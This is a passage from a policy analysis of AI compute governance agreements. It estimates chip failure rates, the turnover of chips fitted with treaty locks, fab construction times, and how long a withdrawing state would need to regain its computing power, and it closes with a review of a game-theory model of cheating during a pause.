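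A state could also keep its cluster useful for longer by holding spare chips. Cao and colleagues kept about 10 per cent more chips than they needed, so that failures did not interrupt service. A damaged cluster can run finished models more easily than it can train new ones, because the work can go to separate groups of chips. Old chips use much more electricity for the same work. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the V100s' electricity cost about 30 times as much per unit of text as the H100s'. A state with plenty of cheap power and no better chips could accept that cost.

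### A range for annual losses

The table turns this evidence into three rates. They are judgements, because no study has followed a large AI cluster through a complete cut-off.

| Case | Conditions after the cut-off | Annual loss | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary parts remain available and only AI chips are scarce | 2% | 94% | 90% |
| Central | Each failed part of any kind costs the state about one AI chip | 7% | 80% | 70% |
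| High | Few repairs are possible, or the chips share a serious defect | 25% | 42% | 24% |

The low rate is the chip failure rate on Delta, under 1 per cent a year, plus a similar amount for boards and network equipment. The central rate is the 6 per cent from the second-hand cluster, rounded up because newer chips have more complicated memory and cooling. The high rate is between IBM's lower failure rate, assuming no repairs, and the 30 per cent based on Titan.

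Most governments could probably stay near the central rate, because ordinary processors, drives and cables are sold worldwide. An agreement that also tried to restrict those parts would have to police far more trade than one covering only AI chips. The central rate implies that half the stock would still work after nine or ten years, but it is not reliable over that long a period. Failures may become more common with age, and there is little evidence on AI chips more than nine years old.

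These losses add to the cost of leaving for an importing state, but slowly. If an importer left a verification-based agreement with all its chips running, it would lose only about a fifth of its computing power to breakdowns in the first three years. That might not do much to deter a government that thinks mainly about the next election.

### How turnover removes locks

A lock built into a chip lasts only as long as the chip stays in use. When an importing state retires a locked chip, the replacement comes from abroad with its own lock, perhaps a better one. A producing state could instead replace its locked chips, as they wear out or become outdated, with unlocked ones bought or made at home. It would not have to tamper with any locks, though the agreement would presumably forbid the switch.

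Chips can turn over much faster than they break, because owners replace working chips with better ones. The table shows how much of the old kind of chip remains if a state retires every chip after six years and switches all its purchases to the new kind on a single date.

| Years after the change | If the stock stays the same size | If the stock grows by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 63% |
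| 2 | 67% | 39% |
| 4 | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of the number of chips. The old chips' share of computing power would fall faster if the new chips were better. A state with a fast-growing stock could therefore cut its exposure to locks by more than half in two years, if it could make enough chips at home. The United States could come close with its partners' help. China's output in 2026 is roughly as large as its stock of frontier chips by Epoch AI's count. Even if that count is too low, China might replace much of its locked stock within several years.

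A producing state that wants to leave therefore has a good reason to wait. Each year that it replaces locked chips with unlocked ones, it has less to lose by leaving. The other members would see its domestic chip industry growing well before it withdrew, but they might struggle to tell whether it was preparing to leave or just buying its own products.

### The old chips at the start of an agreement

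When an agreement begins, the process is reversed. Nearly all the chips in use have no locking mechanism, and locked chips gradually replace them. The table above then shows how long the unlocked chips remain in use.

The starting stock grows every year that the mechanisms are delayed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Much of that money buys AI chips and the data centres to hold them. If the mechanisms reach wide use only in the early to mid-2030s, as one estimate suggests, nearly all the chips sold before then will be unlocked.

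Owners may also keep old chips for longer than six years because nobody can switch them off. If members stopped making unlocked chips today and the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count failed at 7 per cent a year, about 13 million would still work in six years. If the total stock grew by 50 per cent a year, these would make up only about 6 per cent of it by number. But even 1 per cent of the surviving chips would be about as many as a frontier developer typically had in 2025, enough for a serious secret project. That risk could be tolerable under an agreement that tries to keep any state from gaining a large lead, but an agreement that forbids all training above a fixed size would have to address it.

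Aarne and Petrie propose starting with a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' records. They expect it to find most chips, because a few large companies hold the great majority in a limited number of data centres. Inspectors would then check that nobody was gathering unlocked chips into large clusters. The census could still miss secret government data centres, and governments might press companies to falsify their records.

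They also hope that owners could send back some of the old chips to be retrofitted with guarantee processors. This would be disruptive, since owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once it is installed, as Cape Fear Advisors observe. A state unsure about the agreement would have another reason to delay, because after leaving it could no longer count on any chip it had handed over.

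## How long does it take to build an independent chip supply?

A state that already makes AI chips could probably produce unlocked ones within a year of leaving an agreement. A state with no fabs would need at least five years, even if other countries sold it the machines and lent it engineers. If they refused, it would first have to build its own toolmaking industry, which would probably take well over a decade.

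### The stages and their usual length

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) uses an industry database to compare about 635 new fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, just under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days and South-East Asia slowest at 781. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Chinese fabs averaged 675.

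These figures leave out planning, permits and extensions to existing fabs. They also end at the start of production, when a fab may still be making few working chips.

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, includes planning in its figures. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte puts the time from the start of design until the fab can process wafers at 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, and 19 in Taiwan. Exyte seems to assume that projects go well. It allows 13 months for construction in Taiwan, while the Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s in VerWey's data took 21.

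Neither source covers the period after the first wafers, when engineers raise the yield and bring the fab up to full output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that this takes one to two years, after two to three years to build the fab. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to build a rival fab, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's record in Arizona supports his estimate.

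The table combines these sources. The lower construction figures are Exyte's, and the higher ones are VerWey's averages for the 2010s.

| Stage | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits before construction starts | 6 months | 14 months |
| Construction and tool installation, up to first wafers | 13–21 months | 24–30 months |
| Acceptable yield and full volume | 12–24 months | 12–24 months |
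| Total | 2.6–4.3 years | 4.2–5.7 years |

A government in a hurry could waive permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports that these can take 12 to 18 months for a large American fab. The government could also order construction crews to work through the night, as they do in Taiwan. Experienced builders would be harder to find. According to Semiconductor Digest, an Exyte executive told an industry conference that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western builder would need, because Taiwanese builders do this work every day.

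A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 to 6 billion for the building. Most of the rest goes to about 2,000 machines, each with some 50 connections to power, gases, water and other services. Construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but the machines cost about the same everywhere.

Buyers have to order the machines long before the building is ready, since some take more than two years to arrive. Installation cannot start until the temperature, pressure and humidity inside are stable, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but Chen did not expect the machines to start moving in until the last quarter of that year, and TSMC is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027. So even an experienced company can take a year and a half or more to go from a finished building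 to volume production.

All this assumes the manufacturing process already exists. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, at a cost of $12 billion, in May 2020. It started construction in April 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In mid-2023 it delayed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled people to install the machines, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025* reported that TSMC sent about 500 experienced staff from Taiwan. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, three and a half years after construction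 started and four and a half after the announcement.

Fortune (2024) reported in October that TSMC's Arizona fab had a higher yield in early production than similar plants in Taiwan. But TSMC was copying a process it already ran in volume in Taiwan, so its engineers had solved most of the problems before the Arizona fab existed.

The second fab is taking longer. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had begun and that production would start in 2026. It put the combined cost of the two fabs at about $40 billion. It later moved the production date to 2027 or 2028, and the current target is late 2027, nearly five years after construction began.

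TSMC seems to be building fabs faster. Its third fab should receive machines in September 2027, at most 32 months after construction began in 2025, compared with about 46 months for the second. A TSMC executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributed the improvement to a "painful learning curve" in which the company learned which local contractors to use.

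A state leaving an agreement would have almost none of TSMC's advantages. TSMC could buy Dutch, Japanese and American machines and have the makers' engineers install them. It had a working process and hundreds of staff who knew how to run it. Large customers were waiting for the chips, and the American government gave $6.6 billion toward the first three fabs, according to NIST, the agency that administers the grants.

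### Rapidus, and two projects that went wrong

Rapidus in Japan is a closer parallel because it is trying to make advanced chips in a country whose own firms had stopped at about the 40-nanometre generation. Eight Japanese companies founded it in August 2022, but the government supplies most of the money and had committed about 1.7 trillion yen (roughly $12 billion) by 2025. Rapidus estimated it would need about 5 trillion yen to reach mass production.

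Rapidus began building on the northern island of Hokkaido in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and started a pilot line the following April. In July 2025, 22 months after construction began, it announced working prototypes of two-nanometre transistors. A working transistor is weak evidence about the yield of a large processor, though, and Rapidus aims to start volume production by 2027. If it succeeds, it will have taken about five years.

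That would be very fast, but Rapidus relied on established companies. IBM developed the process and trained Rapidus's engineers in New York State, and ASML supplied the EUV machine. Many of the other machines and materials come from Japanese companies. A state under a supply cut-off would have to replace IBM and ASML, and few states have domestic suppliers like Japan's for the other machines and materials.

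Intel had the machines and the engineers for its Ohio project, but the project has still been delayed by five or six years. In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs there at a cost of $20 billion and expected to start production in 2025. TrendForce later reported a delay to the end of 2026, and in February 2025 Intel moved the opening of the first fab to 2030 or 2031. The company was short of cash and had few outside customers to fill the fab. These problems would matter less to a government leaving an agreement, which could buy all the chips itself and ignore the losses. It would still need to produce a lot of wafers, because engineers find and fix faults by studying large numbers of failed chips.

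The collapse of HSMC, in the Chinese city of Wuhan, shows how a state-backed chip project can fail. The company started in 2017 with a plan to spend nearly $20 billion on making advanced logic chips. It hired a former head of research at TSMC and bought an advanced ASML machine, but much of the promised money never arrived. HSMC used the machine as collateral for a bank loan and closed in 2021 without producing any chips commercially.

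### Lead times from three starting points

The ranges below measure the time from the decision to build until volume production. They are judgements based on the cases above and a few others. The right-hand column is much less certain because no state has built an advanced chip industry without foreign machines.

| Starting point | With foreign machines and engineers | After a full cut-off |
|---|---|---|
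| No fabs | 5–8 years | 15 years or more, if ever |
| Fabs for older chips | 3–7 years | Similar if it already has suitable machines, otherwise 10 years or more |
| Makes AI chips and wants another fab | 3–6 years | Similar if it already has the machines |
| Makes AI chips and only needs to drop the mechanism | 4–12 months | 4–12 months |

The estimate for a state with no fabs is five to eight years. Five years is about what Rapidus hopes to achieve and what an experienced company needs in the United States, and the upper figure allows three more years for mistakes. A Gulf state could perhaps be faster by paying a foreign company to build and run the fab, but then its chip supply would depend on that company. If foreign suppliers cut the state off, it would need to make its own lithography machines. China has worked on these for more than two decades and has only just begun to manufacture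 a model that might print advanced chips.

SMIC's history is the best guide to how long a state with older fabs would need. SMIC began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015 and 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and analysts found a 7-nanometre chip from its fabs in 2022. The move from 28 to 7 nanometres took seven years, about three of them for the last step. SMIC used imported machines throughout and had recruited a leading engineer who had worked at TSMC and Samsung. However skilled its workforce, a state whose fabs lack immersion DUV machines could not make the same progress once imports were cut off.

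A state that already makes AI chips can increase output before it finishes another fab by switching existing lines from other chips. Smartphone chips brought in 22 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 66 per cent. If a state's fabs had the same mix and it moved all the phone capacity to high-performance chips, output of those chips would rise by about a third. The switch would take months, but the state would have to do without new phones and would need more memory and packaging.

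### Dropping the mechanism from the design

A producing state may not need any new capacity. If its fabs are making AI chips with locks, it can make the same chips without them. How long this takes depends on where the lock is:

- If the lock is in the chip's built-in software and the keys written into it at the factory, the state can load different software and keys during production. The silicon stays the same.
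- If the lock is a separate guarantee processor, the factory can leave it out of the package. Engineers would then have to reconnect the AI chip to the server and test the result, which might take several months.
- If the lock is part of the AI chip itself, engineers must change the design and order new masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines print from.

Disabling the lock may require only a small change to the chip's design. Ansari describes a proposed lock made of 10,000 security blocks scattered across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Designers normally define a repeated block once and let software copy it, so they could change that one definition to make every block approve every computation.

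The altered chip would still need checking, new masks and about three months in the fab, followed by packaging and testing. A year is a cautious estimate for all of this. If engineers prepared the design before the state left the agreement, only the manufacturing would remain, and the first unlocked chips could appear in four or five months. Other states would be unlikely to see this preparation because, unlike building a fab, it happens on computers.

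The state might not need a new design. No leading AI chip sold in 2026 has a treaty lock, and the companies that designed these chips still have the files. The state could make one of these chips again if its fabs still ran the right process. The chip would be older, perhaps much older if an agreement begins in the 2030s, but it would work with existing software.

So the long lead times in the table protect an agreement against states that do not yet make AI chips. The lock on *new* chips would add only months of delay for states that already make AI chips.

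### Buying machines before leaving

A state that expects a cut-off can buy its machines early. For one leading-edge fab, they would cost about $15 billion, which a large state can afford. Ideally the state would install them straight away, because its staff can't learn to use a machine that is still in a crate, and the maker's engineers may not be available later. Early installation matters most for EUV machines. One of ASML's EUV machines travels in 40 freight containers, as VerWey notes, and probably only ASML could get it running.

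The state could also put up the buildings in advance. VerWey estimates that the shell accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of a new fab's capital cost. If the state had finished the building and installed the machines before leaving the agreement, only the last stage would remain, and the lead time would fall from several years to one or two. Many chemicals have a limited shelf life, so the fab would still need fresh supplies.

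Other members would probably notice a purchase on this scale, though they might take it for ordinary expansion.

### Making more chips of an older kind

A state could also avoid the hardest manufacturing steps by making worse chips in larger numbers. The table shows what the state would need to match 100,000 H100s with copies of Nvidia's older designs. It compares the chips by their speed at 16-bit precision, and the wafer figures assume that 20 chips on each wafer work, about a third of the chips on the wafer.

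| Design | Process generation | Chips needed | Wafers | HBM stacks | Electricity for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 million | 70 MW |
| A100 | 7 nm | 317,000 | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 127 MW |
| V100 | 12 nm | 791,000 | 40,000 | 3.2 million | 237 MW |

The wafers are not a serious obstacle. A fab producing 20,000 wafers a month, the capacity TSMC first planned for Arizona, could supply the V100s in two months. The 237 megawatts of electricity required is also manageable, as it is well within the range of a single large data-centre site.

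Memory is a much bigger problem, because the V100s would need more than six times as many HBM stacks as the H100s. A state short of HBM would therefore relieve one bottleneck by making its HBM shortage worse. It could use ordinary memory instead, but that would slow the chips further. Large models would also run far more slowly on the V100s than the table implies.

A modern design on an old process should outperform a copy of the V100, which dates from 2017. It could use the coarser number formats that Nvidia has since adopted, which allow more computation per transistor. Even so, this approach is much better suited to running existing models than to training frontier models. It could save a state that wants to keep running existing models several years, since a 12-nanometre fab needs no EUV and much less repeated exposure than a seven-nanometre one.

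### How much time could AI save?

AI already speeds up parts of chip design. Google has used it since 2020 to arrange components on its own AI chips, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional software. AI also helps calculate mask patterns and find the causes of defects.

The evidence from fabs in 2026 is much less dramatic. In January TSMC (2026) put the productivity gain from AI in its own fabs at 1 or 2 per cent. That is worth a lot of money to a company of its size, but it would hardly change when a new fab opens. Six months later, Wei gave his estimate of five to seven years for a new process and added that there were "no shortcuts".

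These remarks may soon be out of date, because AI is improving quickly and chipmakers are slow to change a process that works. But even a large improvement would leave much of the schedule unchanged. If AI halved both the time for design and permits and the time needed to reach full volume, an American fab would take 37 to 43 months instead of 50 to 62, using Exyte's figure of 24 months for construction. That would save between a quarter and a third of the total time, and construction would take up more than half of the shorter schedule.

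For now, AI can help least with construction. Building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel and 5,600 miles of cable. Exyte's executive recommends testing a detailed digital model of the fab before construction starts, to find clashes and faults early. Better AI should help with this testing, but people still have to pour the concrete and connect the machines.

The AI boom may have slowed newcomers down in 2026. Wei said in April that TSMC was bringing forward as many equipment deliveries as it could and that supply was still very tight. In July he announced another $100 billion for Arizona, and TSMC's finance chief expected no bottlenecks because the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance. A new chipmaker has no such arrangement and would have to wait behind TSMC for equipment.

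AI could be most useful to a state that only has to remove a lock from its chips. Nearly all the work before manufacturing is editing a design and checking that it still functions, and AI systems can already do much of that kind of engineering. If they cut that work to a few weeks, getting unlocked chips would take little longer than fabrication and packaging.

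## When does the cost of leaving run out?

A state that already makes AI chips could regain its former computing power two or three years after leaving, provided its fabs can replace about half of its former stock of chips each year. A state that still has to build fabs would need most of a decade, and a state that never builds any would not recover. But regaining the old level ends the cost of leaving only if the other parties have not added chips in the meantime. If they keep adding them quickly, even a state that makes its own chips ends up far behind.

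### The calculation

A departing state's computing power consists of the old chips that still work and the new ones it has made since:

C(t) = u × S × e^(−λt) + (P/λ) × (1 − e^(−λ(t − L)))

- C(t) is the state's usable computing power t years after it leaves, in H100-equivalents.
- S is its stock of chips on the day it leaves.
- u is the share of that stock it can still use, from 0 if every chip locks to 1 if none do.
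- λ is the rate at which chips break down. At λ = 0.10, the state loses just under 10 per cent of its working chips in a year.
- P is the number of unlocked H100-equivalents it makes each year.
- L is the delay in years before that production starts. Until then, the second part of the formula is zero.

(The constant e is about 2.718.) The second part grows more and more slowly, because the new chips break down at the same rate as the old ones. It levels off at P/λ, where a year's output just replaces that year's failures.

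Suppose a state starts with S = 1 million H100-equivalents, loses them at a rate of λ = 0.10 a year, and can make P = 0.5 million a year. If all its old chips lock, it is back at 1 million when 5 × (1 − e^(−0.1(t − L))) = 1. This takes about 2.2 years if the state is already making unlocked chips, and about 8.2 years if it needs six years to start. An importer whose chips keep working has no production, so its stock only shrinks. After five years it has 0.61 million H100-equivalents, about 2 per cent as much as a rival that started level and doubled its stock every year.

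| Years after leaving | Producer, old chips locked | Builder with a six-year delay, old chips locked | Importer, old chips working | Rival that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 million | 0 | 0.90 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 0.91 million | 0 | 0.82 million | 4 million |
| 5 | 1.97 million | 0 | 0.61 million | 32 million |
| 8 | 2.75 million | 0.91 million | 0.45 million | 256 million |

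For almost two years, the importer with working chips has more computing power than the producer with locked chips. So at first, whether the agreement can disable chips matters more than whether the state has fabs.

The formula assumes constant output and ignores the time needed to install the chips.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for a producer whose old chips all lock, and it assumes no delay unless stated. The ranges for the loss rate and the delay come from the evidence on chip failures and fab construction. The shares of usable chips are the proportions of the stock made before locks became standard, measured one year and four years after that point, if the stock grows by 50 per cent a year. The largest output is the upper estimate for China in 2028.

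| Input | Values tried | Years to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 2% or 25% a year (λ = 0.02 or 0.29) | 2.0 or 3.0 |
| Usable share of old chips | 63% or 12% | 0.9 or 2.0 |
| Annual output | 2 million or 0.25 million | 0.5 or 5.1 |
| Delay before production | 4 months or 8 years | 2.6 or 10.2 |
| Old stock | 1 million or 4 million | 2.2 or 16 |

The delay matters most for a state without fabs, since each year of delay adds a year to the recovery. For a state that already has fabs, recovery depends mainly on annual output as a share of the old chip stock. If that share is smaller than the chip failure rate, λ, the state never fully recovers, because its chips start failing as fast as it makes them before the stock reaches its old size.

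China's stock is probably closer to 4 million H100-equivalents than to the 1 million in the worked example. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of the largest AI data centres as about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies about 44 million worldwide. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which also reports Epoch AI's data, gives China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power. China's stock would then be a little over 4 million H100-equivalents, several times what the older count of 1.12 million frontier chips suggested.

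If an agreement could lock all of those chips, China would need 16 years to replace them by making half a million chips a year, about 5 years at 1 million and 2.2 years at 2 million. The loss rate matters much more when output is small relative to the stock. At half a million a year, replacement would take about 9 years if China lost 2 per cent of its chips annually, but China would never recover if it lost 25 per cent. The cost of leaving could therefore last a decade or more under today's production limits, but only a few years if China's memory makers expand as planned.

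The United States is in a much stronger position if its partners keep supplying it. By one estimate, it had about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing capacity at the end of 2025 and received 78 per cent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. If it lost the use of 33 million H100-equivalents, its entire stock in this example, and then received unlocked chips equal to 78 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2026 output each year, it would regain the lost capacity about two years after deliveries began.

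### If the others freeze, and if they keep growing

So far we have compared the departing state with its own past, but in a race what matters is how it compares with the states that stayed. The table shows the worked example after five years, varying only the growth rate of a rival that started with 1 million H100-equivalents.

| Rival's annual growth | Importer's share of rival's computing power | Producer's share of rival's computing power |
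|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 197% |
| 1.5 times | 8% | 26% |
| 2 times | 2% | 6% |
| 2.5 times | 0.6% | 2% |
| 3.3 times | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The two fastest rates come from recent history. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds somewhat slower growth in sales, with the computing power sold each quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Neither rate is likely to last for five years, since the faster one would multiply the world's computing power by almost 400. But even if a rival grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a producer with constant output would have about a quarter as much computing power as the rival after five years. Against a rival that doubles every year, it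 would never have more than a quarter as much.

Growth in H100-equivalents may understate how far an old stock of chips falls behind. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. If a rival's capacity grew at those rates, after one year an importer would have 35 per cent of the rival's raw computing power but could run only about 20 per cent as many agents.

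China already faces a growing rival while it is free to import some chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

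For a state that produces chips, the cost of leaving runs out soonest when the agreement freezes computing power. A producer that leaves catches up with a rival that stays frozen after 2.2 years, gains from having left from then on, and has nearly twice as much computing power as the rival after five years. An agreement that lets members keep adding chips and restricts only how they use them can make leaving costly for much longer. The parties to a freeze could also end it when someone leaves. If the withdrawal were open, they would have most of the 2.2 years to restart their own production, provided they had kept their fabs in working order.

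### How better algorithms change the cost

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a small supply of chips can do more each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra training computation adds when the methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. The range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because the three Llama families produced different estimates.

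Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, get a lower figure from direct experiments. They trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, and the experiments were tiny by frontier standards.

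Multiplying C(t) by the annual improvement factor raised to the power t accounts for such progress. If the improvement is sixfold a year, the producer in the worked example would need about eight months, instead of 2.2 years, to match what its old million chips could do on the day it left. At 1.9 times a year, it would need about 13 months. Either way, a cut-off would do little to stop a producing state from reaching a *fixed* level of capability, such as the ability to build a particular weapon.

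The state's position relative to its rivals improves much less, because they can use better algorithms too. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer with constant computing power would gain about 0.3 units a year from algorithms alone, so it would fall behind the frontier by about 0.25 units a year. Breakdowns hardly change this, since a 10 per cent fall in computing power lowers capability by less than 0.02 units.

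The scale also suggests that the importer's 2 per cent share after five years would leave it less far behind than it might seem. If the importer had the same algorithms as its rival, training with one-fiftieth of the computation would put it about 0.67 units behind, or a little over a year at the frontier's recent pace. This is a rough extrapolation from a few Llama models, and it applies only to the quality of the best model each side can train. With 2 per cent of its rival's chips, the importer could still run only about 2 per cent as many copies of an equally demanding model.

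In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave these figures, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

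At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Under a cut-off, the lower estimate of China's output is about 42,000 H100-equivalents a month. One month's output could perform the same number of operations in ten weeks if the chips worked well together. A site with 10,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten say is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could do so in ten months. They list four draft agreements with a fixed limit on training. Two of these would ban only runs above 10^27 operations, though both would require a licence for much smaller ones.

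backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that it covers only *most* of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for running the finished model. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

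A state with few chips would also find it harder to make algorithmic progress of its own. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a state with as many researchers as its rival but 2 per cent of the computing power would make about a sixth as much progress. This overestimates the state's progress, because AI systems now do part of the research labour and need chips themselves.

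Borrowed algorithms may also help a small user less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. This would hurt a small importer more than China, whose domestic chip output is enough for training runs of 10^26 operations.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated because algorithms have become more efficient, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That seems right for reaching any fixed level of capability. It is less convincing when states are racing each other, because the side with more chips can apply the same methods on a larger scale. How much a departing state benefits from more efficient algorithms therefore depends on whether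 the others publish their methods or keep them secret.

### Gan's model of the response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long an agreement to pause frontier AI can hold between a leader and a follower. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume improving its models. The other side then has a response window in which to discover this and react.

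Gan's starting assumptions come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. AI has just become able to automate machine-learning engineering, and at full speed it would surpass human scientists in every field 18 months later. The follower is six months behind. Its progress comes from its own research and from learning what the leader has already done. This learning closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. In a simplified version with steady research, the follower catches a halted leader after

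T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Both sides' computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research speed doubles only once a year. A follower that cheats later in the pause has more chips to close the same gap, so it catches up faster. If the leader can restart immediately, the response window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

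Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and control over AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a state's payoff and developing AI subtracts 0.8. If both comply, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. By the same calculation, a state gets 3.2 for cheating without a response, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 for staying paused while the other cheats.

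If the other side discovers cheating within the window, the cheating state ends up in the open race. If monitoring produces m discoveries a month on average and the window is w months long, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when m × w is at least ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)), or 0.383. But the agreement raises each state's payoff by only 1.5 compared with a race, and monitoring that produces one discovery a month lowers it by 27, so neither state will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

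The follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause. Until then both sides can have reason to join and comply, although a race also remains a stable outcome. Gan varies several assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
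| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power | Never supportable |

The figure of 31.8 months is partly due to the pause lasting 36 months, because a cheat that left any later could not catch up before the pause ended.

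Gan calls these inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The direction of the result is more credible than the dates, since a growing stock of idle chips makes a sudden breakout faster. But Gan also models being overtaken for a while as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first, so if only arriving first matters, the follower has nothing to gain from cheating.

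The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

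### What separate importers and producers would change

Gan treats chips as a stock that grows by itself, at the same rate on both sides. Nobody makes, sells or locks the chips, and they never break down. The closest Gan comes to modeling chip controls is a set of cases with a weaker follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens the time to 14.9. In this model, protecting algorithms therefore delays the follower more than restricting chips does.

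That result depends on a follower that does very little research of its own, only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would support. By Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. With Gan's diminishing returns, it could do research about 37 per cent as fast. In Gan's results, agreements last until month 8.0 for a follower at 27 per cent and month 2.5 for one at 42 per cent. An agreement with a follower like China would end between those two months, far short of 18.9 months, and chip supply would matter more to that follower than in Gan's main case.

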